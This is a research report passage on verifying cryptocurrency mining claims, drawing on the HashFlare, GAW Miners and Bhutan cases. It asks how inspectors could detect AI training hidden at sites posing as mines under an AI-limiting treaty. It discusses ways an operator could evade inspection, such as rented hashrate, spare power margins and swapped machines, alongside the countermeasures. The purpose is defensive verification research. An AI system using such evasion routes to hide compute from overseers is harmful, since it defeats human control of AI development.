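If HashFlare paid the correct rate, as the defence argued, a customer who checked its mining claim by comparing payments with the contract's expected output would have found nothing wrong, even though HashFlare had bought some of the coins instead of mining them.

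### What customers could see

Customers could see that withdrawals were difficult. The Record's *US, Estonian authorities arrest two over $575 million cryptocurrency fraud* (2022) describes prosecutors' claim that HashFlare resisted paying, partly by demanding identity documents first. This was a reason for suspicion but weak evidence about whether it was really mining, since honest financial companies also check identities and a real miner can run short of cash.

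Customers could not tell from their displayed balances whether HashFlare was mining. They could check a balance against the network's hashrate and block reward, but HashFlare could use the same figures to calculate and display the expected balance without mining anything. Prosecutors found that the balances were false by examining HashFlare's actual mining capacity.

In 2018 HashFlare announced that it was shutting down, blaming energy costs and saying that Bitcoin mining was no longer profitable. Outsiders could not easily test this claim either. An electricity bill would have been a good test, because a company with a small fraction of the machines it claims also has a small fraction of the expected electricity costs. According to CoinDesk, prosecutors alleged that the founders kept mining for themselves with machines they had bought with customers' money.

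The 14 TH/s Antminer S9, a common mining machine of the period, used 98 J/TH. A company would have needed about 71,000 of these machines and 98 MW of power for every 1 EH/s it sold. If it had only 1% of that hashrate, it would have had about 700 machines drawing 1 MW. That gap is large enough to notice without a precise estimate of fleet efficiency, because even machines four times as efficient, which did not exist at the time, would have needed 24.5 MW to supply the full 1 EH/s.

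Share counts from an independent mining pool would have been even better. A company that really has hashrate to rent can point it at the customer's own account with the pool, so the customer doesn't have to rely on the seller's website.

### What took an investigation

To compare HashFlare's equipment with the hashrate it had sold, customers needed two totals they didn't have. A customer knew the size of their own contract but not how many others HashFlare had sold. Few could have known how many machines it owned. Even seeing a hall full of them would have proved little without the sales total, since a thousand S9s can serve only 14,000 TH/s of contracts.

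Investigators could get both totals. They worked with the Estonian police to seize or freeze most of the founders' assets. Reed Smith says the founders also gave the Justice Department a customer database. The department has not explained in its announcements how it measured HashFlare's hashrate, but a list of machines and a sales ledger would be enough for a good estimate.

The same records show why HashFlare had to buy coins, delay payments or leave customers unpaid. If its machines did 1% of the hashing it had sold, they could supply only about one of every hundred coins it owed, before fees. Prosecutors said HashFlare both bought coins and resisted withdrawals.

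### Mined coins and bought coins

Holding or paying out bitcoin doesn't show that a company mined it, because the company could have bought it. The operator of the hypothetical 100 MW site from the Riot calculation could fake a month's output by buying about 77 bitcoins, for about $5.5 million at $72,000 each. The operator could then sell them again, so the display would cost almost nothing apart from trading fees and changes in price. Honest miners sometimes buy bitcoin as an investment too, so a large holding is weak evidence either way.

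The coins' history is more informative. A bitcoin payment uses up amounts that the payer received in earlier transactions and creates new amounts for the recipients. Every transaction is public, so anyone can trace a coin back through earlier payments to the coinbase transaction that created it. The network's rules prevent a miner from spending a new reward until 100 more blocks have followed, which takes about 17 hours.

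Newly mined coins are simple to check if the miner works alone and hasn't yet moved the reward, because the coinbase transaction pays the miner's address directly and nobody else has ever owned the coins. A coin from an exchange has usually had many owners. An operator who presents coins created in 2013 as last month's production needs to explain where they came from.

Most miners belong to pools, which makes the check less conclusive. The coinbase transaction normally pays the pool, which then pays its members. Some pools pay for every share, even on days when they find no block, so they may use older coins from their reserves. An honest miner can therefore receive old coins, so the checker should find out whether a payment came from a pool before considering the age of the coins.

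| How the operator got the coins | What the ledger usually shows | Value as evidence of mining |
|---|---|---|
| Mined alone | A coinbase transaction that pays the operator's address | Strong, if the address belongs to the operator |
| Mined through a pool | Regular payments from the pool, in new or old coins | Good, especially if the pool confirms the share counts |
| Bought on an exchange | A long history with many earlier owners | None |
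| Bought from another miner | A short history that leads to a recent coinbase transaction | None, though the coins are new |

The last row is the main weakness of the test. A short history shows that somebody mined the coins recently, but the holder may have bought them from that miner. The checker has to establish whose address first received the reward or the pool's payout. Researchers had to solve the same attribution problem for Bhutan's state mines.

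Mixing also makes newly mined coins hard to trace. If someone combines one newly mined bitcoin with nine old ones in a transaction that pays one bitcoin to one person and nine to another, the ledger doesn't show who got the new coin. An analyst can treat both payments as 10% new, or assume that the first coins in were the first out, but these are accounting conventions. A cloud mining company that keeps all its funds together could produce mixed payments like these even if all its mining were real.

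For this reason, a single payout would rarely have proved anything to a HashFlare customer. A far more useful check would have been to add up everything HashFlare's addresses had received from coinbase transactions and pools, and compare the total with what it owed its customers. That requires a complete list of the addresses, which companies selling mining contracts normally don't publish, though they may have to hand it over if they are investigated.

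The method also varies between currencies. Ethereum records a single balance for each account, so old and new coins can't be told apart once they are in the same account. But while Ethereum still used mining, every block recorded the address that received its reward. A checker could add up the rewards for an operator's or a pool's address without following individual coins.

### GAW Miners

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had already brought a similar case in December 2015, against GAW Miners, a Connecticut company, and its founder, Homero Joshua Garza. Between August and December 2014, GAW and a sister company sold about $20 million worth of contracts called Hashlets to more than 10,000 investors, promising them a share of the companies' mining profits. The SEC alleged that the companies had sold far more computing power than they owned, so their mining could not cover the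 daily returns they owed, and that they made up the difference with other investors' money. Garza pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2017 and received a 21-month prison sentence the next year.

The SEC's case, like HashFlare's, depended on comparing the hashrate sold with the hashrate owned. A company that mines only for itself sells no hashrate, so the checker would need a different figure to compare with the hashrate it owns, such as the hashrate the company has declared to an inspector or the amount its electricity should produce.

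### Where the comparison with a hidden AI site breaks down

Potapenko, Turõgin and Garza lied about mining to take money from customers. Prosecutors and the SEC did not accuse any of them of hiding another kind of computation. HashFlare probably used little electricity compared with a large mine. The money laundering charge against its founders involved thousands of mining machines, but 5,000 S9s would draw only about 7 MW, less than a cluster of 10,000 H100s.

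A meter reading would have exposed HashFlare, which had too little power for the hashing it claimed. The same check could make an AI site posing as a mine more believable, because the site would have plenty of power even though it did too little hashing.

HashFlare also had hundreds of thousands of customers, many of whom had reason to complain when they couldn't withdraw their coins. If a supposed mine has no outside customers, its owner owes coins to nobody, so an inspector can't count on complaints.

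Police arrested HashFlare's founders in November 2022, more than seven years after the company began selling contracts and three years after it closed. An inspector looking for hidden AI training could not wait that long, because a 100 MW cluster of H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about a month.

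## Bhutan: state mining found through pool payouts

Bhutan, a Himalayan kingdom of about 800,000 people, mined Bitcoin for years without disclosing it, whereas HashFlare reported mining that it mostly didn't do. Journalists found the mining buildings in satellite images, and a data company found the coins on Bitcoin's public ledger. The ledger work matters more for checking mining claims, because it shows how well coins can be traced to a mine's owner without the owner's cooperation.

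### How the mining came to light

The miner was Druk Holding and Investments (DHI), the Bhutanese state's investment company. The first hints came from bankruptcy court filings from failed crypto companies, including the lenders Celsius and BlockFi, which showed that DHI had dealt with them. Blockworks (2023) pointed out in April 2023 that DHI had never disclosed these dealings. DHI's chief executive, Ujjwal Deep Dahal, then told a local newspaper that the company had been mining for a "few years". According to Blockworks' *Bhutan Has Mined Bitcoin Since It Was Worth $5K*, DHI started mining when a bitcoin cost about $5,000. Fortune (2024) dates the start to April 2019.

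On 3 May 2023, DHI (2023) announced a partnership with the mining company Bitdeer to build new mines running on hydropower. The locations of DHI's own mines were still secret. In November, Forbes published four of the locations, which it had found using satellite images and information from people who knew about Bhutan's crypto investments. Business Insider's *Remote mountain Kingdom of Bhutan is operating secret, state-owned Bitcoin mining facilities* (2023) describes the images as showing long, rectangular mining units and cooling systems surrounded by forest and mountains.

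*Gambling to develop* (Yusuf, 2026) places one mine on the site of an abandoned "education city" and the others near the Dochula Pass, Trongsa and Dagana. Yusuf writes that spending on chips had passed $200 million by 2022 and that total spending had reached an estimated $539 million by mid-2023. That total is about a sixth of Bhutan's 2024 national product of $3.1 billion.

The images showed buildings that looked like mines but didn't show what the machines inside had produced. On 16 September 2024, Arkham (2024), a company that labels addresses on public ledgers with their owners' names, announced that it had found DHI's bitcoin. Arkham's *Royal Government of Bhutan BTC Holdings* (2024) put the total at just over 13,000 coins, worth $764 million, which made Bhutan the fourth-largest government holder. According to Blocktrainer, one public tracker had previously listed Bhutan's holdings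 as 621 coins.

### From a block to an owner

Bitcoin's ledger records payments between addresses and contains no names. Anyone can create addresses for free, and one owner may have thousands, so tracing a block to an owner takes an analyst several steps.

The first step is to identify the pool. Miners can write anything in a small part of the coinbase transaction, and most pools write their name there. These tags are unsigned, so a miner could write another pool's name, and some blocks have no tag. *A Deep Dive into Bitcoin Mining Pools* (2019) therefore also used the addresses that received the rewards. Over five years, this method attributed about 35,000 more blocks than the website blockchain.info had, roughly 13% of all blocks mined.

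Knowing the pool doesn't narrow the search much. Wang, Chu and Yang (2019) found in *Measurement and Analysis of the Bitcoin Networks* that a few pools control most of the network's computing power, so each of them has many members.

The next step is to follow the pool's payouts, which many pools send in batches. One transaction pays some members and sends the remainder to a new address, from which the next transaction pays more members, and so on. *Knowledge Discovery in Cryptocurrency Transactions* (2020) describes the result as a chain, and an analyst who recognises it can read off the members' addresses. *Tracking the circulation routes of fresh coins in Bitcoin* (Lin and Liu, 2019) automates part of this work with an algorithm that compares the routes newly mined coins take out of different pools. The algorithm uses the differences to identify the miners and infer how each pool divides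 its rewards.

*A Deep Dive into Bitcoin Mining Pools* traced four weeks of payouts from three pools that together had more than half the network's hashrate. In each pool, 20 or fewer recipients received over half the money. Some miners worked for all three pools at once, so an analyst who traces only one pool can miss much of an owner's output.

Makarov and Schoar (2021) did the same on a larger scale in *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market*. They built a database linking addresses to real entities, then traced rewards from the 20 largest pools to their miners. The top 10% of miners controlled 90% of mining capacity, and the top 0.1%, about 50 miners, controlled close to half. If mining were equally concentrated on today's 957 EH/s network, the top 50 miners would average about 190 MW each, assuming hardware that uses 20 J/TH. An owner with enough power for a large AI cluster should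 therefore be one of a fairly small number of large recipients.

These counts depend on clustering, or grouping addresses that seem to have the same owner. A Bitcoin payment can draw on coins from several addresses, but the sender needs the secret key to each one, so analysts usually assume that addresses spent from together have the same owner. This assumption fails when several people build a joint transaction. It can also make a custodian, a company that stores coins and holds the keys for many customers, look like one enormous miner. An owner who never spends from two addresses together looks like two smaller owners.

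Clustering groups addresses but doesn't identify their owner. That takes a source outside the ledger, such as a court filing, an exchange's customer records or the owner's own statement. Arkham didn't explain in its announcement how it first found DHI's addresses, but it described one check. It compared the dates when mined coins arrived with time-lapse satellite images of the mines under construction, and the timelines matched.

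That is reasonable evidence, though many other miners were also expanding in 2023. The attribution became much stronger in May 2026, when a DHI representative answered questions about the addresses. According to ForkLog's *Bhutan Denies Selling 13,000 BTC from National Reserve*, which draws on CoinDesk's reporting, the representative didn't dispute that the addresses belonged to DHI.

The list of addresses was probably incomplete from the start. Blocktrainer notes that the labelled coins begin in early 2021, but DHI's own account implies that it was mining by March 2020 at the latest, so at least nine months of output must have gone to other addresses.

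### How pools pay

A payout measures a miner's work, but how well depends on the pool's rules.

Under pay per share, the pool pays a fixed price for every share whether or not it finds a block, so the pool carries the risk of bad luck. The price is the share's expected value minus the pool's fee. If one share in 100 million also meets the network's target, the expected value is a hundred-millionth of the block reward. A checker who knows the price can divide the payout by it to get the number of shares.

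Full pay per share works the same way but adds an average of Bitcoin's transaction fees. A checker who overlooks this will overestimate the miner's hashrate by the percentage that the fees add to the payout, usually a few per cent.

Under pay per last N shares, the pool pays only when it finds a block, and it divides that block's reward among the most recent N shares. Members therefore earn more when the pool is lucky. If a pool averages 30 blocks a day, its daily total varies by about 18% through chance alone. Over 30 days the average is 900 blocks and the variation falls to about 3%, so a monthly total from such a pool is still a good measure of hashrate.

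Members can also switch pools. *Knowledge Discovery in Cryptocurrency Transactions* cites an analysis of two pools, Kano and Slush, in which miners who hopped between pools earned about three times as much as those who stayed. When a miner's payouts from a pool drop, the checker has to find out whether the miner lost hashrate or moved some of it to another pool.

### Estimating Bhutan's hashrate

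Suppose a miner receives P bitcoins a day after the pool keeps a fraction f as its fee. If all miners together earn B bitcoins a day and the network's hashrate is H, the miner's hashrate is about P × H / (B × (1 − f)).

In October 2024, Arkham (2024) reported that Bhutan was mining about 8.6 bitcoins a day, down from about 26 in 2023. It suggested that this might be due to the 2024 halving, which cut the block reward from 6.25 to 3.125 bitcoins, or to the growth of the network. The formula can test these explanations. The table leaves out pool fees and transaction fees, which partly cancel out, and derives the network's hashrate from its difficulty.

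| Period | Bhutan's coins per day | All miners' coins per day | Bhutan's share | Network hashrate | Bhutan's hashrate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 26 | 900 | 2.9% | about 370 EH/s | about 10.7 EH/s |
| October 2024 | 8.6 | 450 | 1.9% | about 660 EH/s | about 12.6 EH/s |

If Bhutan's machines had stayed the same, the halving and the network's growth would have cut its output from 26 coins a day to 7.3. It was earning 8.6, so its hashrate had probably risen slightly even though its output had fallen by two-thirds. The 2023 estimate is the weaker of the two because the network's hashrate nearly doubled that year. If the figure of 26 coins a day applies only to the last months of 2023, Bhutan had about 14 EH/s then and slightly less by October 2024. Bhutan did not switch off most of its machines in either case.

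A second count matches the October figure. Blockworks' *The Kingdom of Bhutan is onchain and mining millions in BTC* reports that DHI had sent 1,358.64 bitcoins to exchanges since June, 318 more than it mined in that time. This implies that it mined about 1,041, or four months' output at 8.6 a day. Both counts probably rely on the same labelled addresses, so any omission would affect both.

At 12.6 EH/s, Bhutan's machines needed about 250 MW if they used 20 J/TH, or 380 MW if they used 30 J/TH. The 130 MW difference is enough to power 13 clusters of 10,000 H100s each.

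### Evidence of the machines and the country

Winning nonces can help with the efficiency problem because they are unevenly distributed. Researchers first used this unevenness to study Bitcoin's earliest blocks. A distinctive mining pattern links about 22,000 of those blocks to a single miner, and Arkham's *Top BTC Holders* (2026) uses this pattern to attribute 1.096 million bitcoins to Satoshi Nakamoto, the currency's pseudonymous creator.

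Coin Metrics, a data company, applied the idea to modern machines in *The Signal & the Nonce* (2023). A nonce is a 32-bit number with about 4.3 billion possible values, and an ASIC's designers divide that range among the chip's circuits in a fixed way. Different models therefore leave different patterns in the nonces they find. Coin Metrics worked out which mixture of models best explained the nonces in the blocks, then used the models' known efficiencies to estimate the whole network's power use. Its estimate for May 2023 was about 13 GW, somewhat below Cambridge's estimate at the time.

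This works for the whole network because it produces more than 4,000 blocks a month. A 100 MW mine working alone finds about 25 a month, far too few to reveal its mix of machine models. But every share also has a nonce, and a mine of that size sends a pool enormous numbers of shares. If the pool kept the nonces, a checker could compare them with the machines the operator claims to own. That would be valuable at a site like Rockdale, where the main uncertainty was the fleet's efficiency.

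Pools also see the IP addresses their members connect from. For its mining map, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated each country's share of Bitcoin's hashrate using location data from these addresses, which several pools volunteered. Those pools had only about a third of the network's hashrate, and many were Chinese, so the sample may not have represented the rest of the network.

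A connection's apparent location can also be wrong. Cambridge warned that the map's shares for Germany and Ireland were probably inflated, because it knew of no large mines there and miners could be connecting through intermediaries. China's share fell to zero in July and August 2021, after the government banned mining, and was back at about 22% in September. That many machines can't leave a country and return within two months. Most of them had presumably kept running while their owners hid their location, so the map can be wrong when miners are hiding, which is when a checker most needs it.

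### When the coins stopped arriving

In late 2024, coins began to leave the addresses Arkham had labelled. The Block's *Bhutan government moves another 100 BTC* (2026) dates the peak to October 2024, while The Bhutanese's *Bitcoin price drop and where Bhutan stands* puts it a year later. The March figure below comes from SunOnline's *Bhutan'un 32.7 Million Dollar ge Bitcoin Aa Wallet thakakah Badhalukoffi* (2026) and the June figure from Haberler's *Bhutan'dan Binance'e dikkat çeken bir Bitcoin transferi daha* (2026).

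| Date | Bitcoins at addresses labelled as Bhutan's |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | About 13,000 |
| Early 2026 | About 5,700 |
| 25 March 2026 | 4,453 |
| 12 May 2026 | 3,119 |
| 18 June 2026 | Under 1,750 |

By May 2026, according to The Block, the labelled addresses had also gone more than a year without receiving a payment above $100,000, and people had begun to speculate that Bhutan had stopped mining.

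DHI denies this. In The Bhutanese's *DHI Clarifies That It Retains More Than 10,000 Bitcoins*, it says that it still has well over 10,000 coins and that its mines, with a capacity of just under 500 MW, are in full operation. It says it used to keep its own keys on hard drives and now pays licensed custodians to store the coins and earn a return of 5 to 6% on them. Newly mined coins also go to the custodians, where Arkham doesn't track them.

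The ledger doesn't show whether DHI sold the coins or kept them. Some went to Binance, OKX, Galaxy Digital and QCP Capital, which trade coins for customers, and a transfer to such a company looks the same whether the owner means to sell the coins or leave them there. An Arkham analyst quoted by ForkLog thought sales were likely but conceded this couldn't be confirmed. When DHI moved another 491 coins in August, SunOnline couldn't tell whether the receiving wallets belonged to a trading company or to DHI itself.

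DHI's statement that it sells only small amounts, to pay for expenses such as electricity and new machines, is harder to accept. A source told The Bhutanese that mining a bitcoin costs DHI $45,000 to $50,000, at a time when the price was $61,895. DHI therefore has to sell roughly three-quarters of what it mines to cover its costs, unless much of that cost is depreciation or the money comes from elsewhere.

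The company's claim that it is still mining is more convincing. Falling profits are a poor explanation for a halt in early 2025, because bitcoin's price reached $126,000 that October. Even the highest estimate of mining costs at the time, which The Bhutanese traces to a Bitdeer official, was $80,000 per bitcoin. A halt would have meant that a company with cheap hydropower switched off its machines shortly before some of their most profitable months. It could have found another use for the power, but a change of wallets explains the missing payouts more simply.

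National electricity figures don't show whether DHI's machines are running. The newspaper *The Bhutanese* found that mining used "a good chunk" of domestic consumption. Business Bhutan's *Electricity fosters structural transformation of the Economy* reports that the country imported 418.9 million kWh in March 2026, compared with 195.7 million a year earlier. The increase equals a continuous load of 300 MW. But Bitdeer, which also owns mines in Bhutan, was drawing 454 MW of imported power at its new site in Gelephu early in the year, so it could account for the whole increase even if DHI's machines were off.

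A checker could learn more by estimating how much DHI should be earning. If 400 MW reached machines that use 20 J/TH, they would produce 20 EH/s, or about 2.1% of the network's hashrate. That would earn about 9.4 bitcoins a day, worth more than $580,000 at June's price. Income of that size should still be visible in the pools' payouts, even if nobody has identified the recipient. The checker could look for addresses that began receiving about 2% of all mining rewards around the time the old ones stopped.

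Seasonal changes in pool payouts could also help locate a mine. Bhutan's rivers run low in winter, so DHI has to import electricity at 4.5 to 5 ngultrum (around five US cents) per kWh, and it says it then shuts down its less efficient machines. Payouts that fell every January and recovered with the rains would fit a Bhutanese mine much better than one in Texas, where miners cut back most in summer.

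An inspector who relied on Arkham's labels in May 2026 would have found several hundred megawatts of mining capacity and no sign of mining. Under a treaty that limited AI training, that could have led to a serious accusation, even though DHI, if it is telling the truth, had only changed where it kept its coins. Steady payouts are good evidence that an owner is mining, but their absence is much weaker evidence that it has stopped.

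### From an owner to a building

Even a perfect attribution would have identified only DHI, which has at least four mines. Its payouts would look the same if one mine closed and another grew. Companies also rent out hashrate, so an owner can receive genuine payouts for work that someone else's machines did in another country.

Part of the payment may also be missing from the ledger. A pool owned by an exchange can credit a member's account there without making a Bitcoin transaction, and the member can sell the coins without withdrawing them. Pools with different names may share an operator or custodian, in which case the tag on a block is weak evidence of who paid the miner.

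A pool's own records would fill many of these gaps. They show how many shares each account sent, and the pool can usually separate these by machine or group of machines. They also show where the pool sent the money, including credits that never reached the ledger. These records would have settled the argument over DHI quickly, since an account that kept sending shares throughout 2025 and 2026 would prove that the mining continued, whichever wallet received the coins.

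Pool records show less about which building the machines are in, because members choose their machines' names and a connection may pass through another country, as the Cambridge map showed. A large miner can also run its own pool, and then the only records are its own. A checker would also need hourly electricity readings from each of DHI's four sites to tie shares to that site.

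## Having a miner prove its output to an inspector

Arkham had to infer Bhutan's mining from payments on a public ledger, and it had no further evidence once the coins began going to other addresses. An operator that wants to convince inspectors can give them better evidence, the shares its machines produce continuously. An inspector can check a share without trusting the operator, the pool or a data company's labels.

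*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests using this kind of evidence. It says that for some uses of computers, especially cryptocurrency mining, a verifier can confirm the outputs "quickly and with near-certainty" by examining them, without repeating the computation. The paper calls this analytic output verification but gives it only one sentence, so the details have to come from research on mining pools and from the protocols miners use.

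### A supplement to six other checks

Baker and colleagues want a verifier to be able to confirm what declared AI chips are doing, and to rule out undeclared AI computing at known and hidden data centres. Their working paper for the research organisation RAND describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle achieve both goals on its own. The three technical layers are security features inside the AI chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

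Baker and colleagues class analytic output verification as one of 15 supplementary mechanisms rather than one of the six. They consider these mechanisms, which also include satellite images, financial audits and site inspections, either too narrow to complete any of the verifier's tasks or too easy to get around.

That low ranking seems right for an agreement on AI as a whole, because proof of mining can't help find a data centre that nobody has declared. The method is more useful at a declared mine, because the usual alternative, checking a declared training run, takes much more work. A verifier would have to re-run random segments of the training on trusted chips, then run further tests in case someone had engineered the results to pass. With mining, an inspector can use a single hash to check a share of difficulty one million, which takes a miner about 4.3 × 10^15 hashes to find.

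Baker and colleagues also suggest moving other work in AI data centres to chips that aren't specialised for AI. An inspector could similarly ask the owner of a GPU mine to switch to mining with ASICs. If the owner agreed and removed the GPUs, the inspector would have much less to verify.

### Counting hashes from a log of shares

An inspector can estimate hashrate by counting shares, as a pool does. Pools state a share's difficulty, D, in units of 2^32 guesses (about 4.3 billion), so n valid shares show that someone made about n × D × 2^32 guesses. The relative error of this estimate is about 1/√n.

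The imaginary 100 MW site from the Riot calculation hashes at 5.43 EH/s. If its machines send shares of difficulty one million, they send about 1,260 a second, or 109 million a day, and an inspector can estimate the hashrate from a day's log with an error of about 0.01%. The table shows how much less data would be enough. Its last column converts the error into a share of the 95 MW that the machines use.

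| What the miner sends | Number per day | Size of the block headers | Error in hashrate | Equivalent power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of difficulty 10^6 | 109 million | 8.7 GB | 0.01% | 0.01 MW |
| Shares of difficulty 10^9 | 109,000 | 8.7 MB | 0.3% | 0.3 MW |
| Shares of difficulty 10^11 | 1,090 | 87 kB | 3% | 2.9 MW |
| One status report a minute | 1,440 | 115 kB | 2.6% | 2.5 MW |

The 8.7 MB log is probably sufficient for any inspector. A 1% error in the fleet's estimated efficiency shifts the result by about 1 MW, so including more shares would not make the result much more accurate.

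*Estimation of Miner Hash Rates and Consensus on Blockchains* (Ozisik, Bissias and Levine, 2017) proposed the status reports in the last row so that merchants could judge how much hashing protected a payment. Each miner regularly publishes the 80-byte header of its best attempt since the last report. More guesses tend to produce a smaller best hash, so if the best hashes average V and the reports come every s seconds, the miner's hashrate is about 2^256/(V × s). Under the paper's error bound, an inspector with a day of one-minute reports could say with 95% confidence that the true hashrate was at least 94% of the estimate. The reports take no extra hashing, and a miner could post them on a website.

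An inspector can check a sample of a miner's log instead of taking the whole log away. In the scheme that *FiberPool* (2025) describes, a miner first submits a short hash that commits it to the complete list of shares in a batch. A random number that nobody could have known beforehand then determines a position in the list, and the miner has to produce the share at that position. The share also carries a counter that has to match its position, which should stop a miner from filling the list with copies. *SmartPool* (Luu, Velner and colleagues) had already used similar sampling to let miners pool their work without trusting a central operator.

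One draw is enough for a pool. If a fraction q of the entries are false, the miner fails with probability q and loses credit for the whole batch, so on average it gains nothing by padding the list. An inspector cares about one particular site, so they would want more draws. With 460 draws, a list in which 1% of the entries were false would pass about one time in a hundred.

All of these methods estimate the number of failed guesses from the successful ones. *APoW* (Lerner, 2026) points out that an unsuccessful search leaves nothing to audit, and that proving it cryptographically would take far too much computation. This limits checks on a single machine. At 200 TH/s, it would find a share of difficulty one million about every 21 seconds, so an inspector couldn't detect a ten-second pause. Across a hall of 27,000 machines, the random gaps between shares average out almost completely.

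Lerner proposes a proof of work that lets miners recheck parts of each other's search space while still doing paid work. It is meant to catch miners who submit shares but withhold the rare ones that are full blocks, which costs the pool its reward. Lerner estimates that 25 to 35% of Bitcoin's hashrate is in pay-per-share pools, where withholding can be profitable. Using the scheme fully in Bitcoin would require new network rules and small changes to ASICs. An inspector who counts shares can ignore withholding, because the miner has still done the hashing, but it would distort a count based only on blocks.

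### Adding a number chosen by the inspector

An inspector also has to know when the miner did the work. Every Bitcoin header contains the hash of the previous block, which nobody knows until someone finds that block, so a share can't be older than the block it builds on. If the miner also commits to its new shares every ten minutes, the inspector has an earliest and a latest possible time for each share. The timestamp in the header is weaker evidence because the miner writes it.

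But all miners are building on the same previous block, so its hash doesn't show who did the work or for whom. An operator could hand over shares that someone else had found for an unrelated pool. To prevent this, the inspector can choose a random number and ask the miner to include it in the coinbase transaction, which has room for arbitrary data. The miner hashes that transaction together with all the others in the block into a single summary, which goes in the header that its machines work on.

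To check a share, the inspector looks for the number in the coinbase transaction, uses about a dozen hashes to confirm that the transaction belongs to the header, and hashes the header. Nobody can add the number to an existing share, because that changes the header and therefore its hash. The altered header would have about one chance in 4 × 10^15 of still being a valid share of difficulty one million.

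This costs the miner almost nothing, since a share that carries the number is still an ordinary share and the pool still pays for it. Older ideas for testing miners lack this advantage. Lerner reviews the "pop quiz", in which a pool sends a miner a range of guesses known to contain a solution. The miner can often recognise the quiz, because the quiz doesn't build on the latest block, and can behave well until it ends. Lerner also reviews related audits in which one miner repeats another's search. These add nothing to the pool's effective hashrate, so a miner has little reason to take part.

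Separate numbers for separate sites would also stop a company from counting the same shares twice. DHI could have produced four logs for its four Bhutanese mines, and an inspector wouldn't have needed to know where the coins went.

Miners fetch work from pools and return shares through a protocol called Stratum, and its newer version, Stratum V2, already has a place for the inspector's number. Its *Job Declaration Protocol*, which lets miners choose which transactions to work on, also lets the pool's server (the JDS) add zero-value outputs to the coinbase transaction. The protocol's worked example includes an "arbitrary unspendable output imposed by JDS". The pool could let a trusted third party run this server, and an inspectorate might take that role. The miner may add such outputs too, so an operator could include the inspector's number even if the pool took no interest in inspections.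 If a pool doesn't use this part of Stratum V2, the inspector would need the pool's help, because the pool writes the coinbase transaction itself.

### What a perfect log leaves open

A log with the inspector's number in it shows that someone did at least a certain amount of hashing in a given period. The true amount could be higher, because the operator might have left out some shares. But an operator under suspicion has no reason to do this, since it would make more of its electricity use look unexplained.

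A false miner would want to overstate its hashing, so to expose it, an inspector needs proof of the minimum amount it has done. Bitcoin Magazine's *Slush Pool Introduces Provably Fair Bitcoin Mining* describes a precedent from 2016. Slush Pool had about 4% of Bitcoin's hashrate, and its members had no good way to check whether it was exaggerating its total to pay them less. The pool began publishing everyone's shares, which made it impossible to claim hashing that nobody had done.

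An inspector can use a miner's shares to calculate the minimum power its hashing takes, but not to rule out other computing on the site. Suppose a 100 MW site hashes at 5.43 EH/s and the best mining machines on sale use 15 J/TH. Hashing then takes at least 81 MW, which leaves up to 19 MW. If cooling and other overhead take 5 MW, there is still 14 MW for something else, more than a cluster of 10,000 H100s needs. The shares would look the same if the site were only mining, with machines that use 17.5 J/TH and so take up that 14 MW.

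The shares also don't show where the hashing took place, even if they include the inspector's number, because the number can be sent to machines anywhere. According to Stratum V2's *Protocol Overview*, a single declared job can serve several mining farms with hundreds of thousands of machines between them. An operator could also rent hashrate in another country to produce shares with the right number.

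### Tying the shares to the building

Counting the machines helps with both problems because it sets a maximum for the hashing done in the building, while the log sets only a minimum for hashing done anywhere. At 200 TH/s each, the site would need about 27,000 machines to reach 5.43 EH/s. If the inspector finds ASICs for only 2 EH/s, the other 3.43 EH/s in the log must have come from somewhere else.

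The inspector can also measure the power use and hashrate of a random sample of machines instead of guessing the fleet's efficiency. If efficiency varies by 5% between machines, the average of 100 machines is accurate to about 0.5%, or 0.5 MW at this site. Old fleets with many models would need a larger sample.

Machines' reports about themselves are a poor substitute for a count. Under Stratum V2, a machine gives its maker and should give its model when it connects, but the owner's software supplies both, and the field for a unique identifier may be blank. Large sites often use a proxy that merges thousands of machines' connections to the pool into one. Stratum V2's *Discussion* includes a draft field for the number of machines behind a connection, but only in its list of open questions. It also notes that the protocol's compact messages would let machines send shares individually, without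 a proxy that splits up the work. Individually sent shares would be much more useful to an inspector than a declared number of machines.

Metering each row of machines shows where in the building the power goes. Baker and colleagues suggest putting meters on the power distribution units that feed AI servers, and note that finer metering is more accurate but takes more equipment. Fairly coarse meters could be enough for a mine. If the 95 MW supplied 100 equal rows, each would draw 0.95 MW and send about 13 shares a second at difficulty one million, enough to measure its hashrate to within 0.5% in an hour. The inspector could then calculate joules per terahash for every row. A 10 MW AI cluster would draw more power than ten rows of miners but produce no shares.

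To test whether a row's shares come from that row, the inspector can pick one without warning and switch it off. Its shares should stop when its meter reading drops. Switching a row off for ten minutes would cost the imaginary site about $13 in lost mining, at the bitcoin price of $72,000 used earlier.

Testing location from a distance is harder. Scher and Thiergart describe future AI chips that would prove roughly where they are by how quickly they respond to several servers. An inspector could try this with mining by sending a new number and timing the first share that contains it. But signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the machines took 50 milliseconds to switch to the new work and return a share, the inspector would have to allow for them being up to 5,000 km farther away. The test might rule out another continent, but it couldn't distinguish the declared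 site from one in the next town.

An inspector can check some things only by visiting the site. Meters don't record electricity that bypasses them, so Baker and colleagues would have inspectors look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators, and compare the meter readings with the site's cooling equipment and heat output. They also mention that International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors compare nuclear facilities with their declared designs, including during construction, to make sure there are no hidden rooms.

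The log of shares is most useful between visits, since an inspector standing in the hall can see whether it contains GPUs and may not need the log. Suppose an inspector counts the machines and finds nothing wrong, and the owner later replaces 10 MW of them with GPUs. The site's load would stay the same but its hashrate would fall by more than a tenth, which the inspector could see in the log within minutes. Breakdowns and shutdowns during high electricity prices also lower the hashrate, but they should lower the load too. The owner could still try to replace the missing hashrate with hashing done elsewhere, so the row tests would have to continue.

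Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace technical methods that aren't ready yet. They propose that inspectors count the chips in AI data centres and install cameras to make sure none leave. In a mine, the cameras would instead have to watch for new equipment coming in. A camera at each loading door and a daily log of shares would probably be cheaper than keeping an inspector there, though nobody seems to have tried it.

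### What the miner has to reveal

An inspector who knows a site's hashrate can work out its income, and miners have spent years trying to keep that information private. In *Hardening Stratum, the Bitcoin Pool Mining Protocol*, Recabarren and Carbunar (2017) showed that because the original Stratum protocol was unencrypted, anyone with access to a miner's traffic, or even just logs of it, could infer the miner's earnings. They also built an attack that hijacked miners' shares and the payouts for them.

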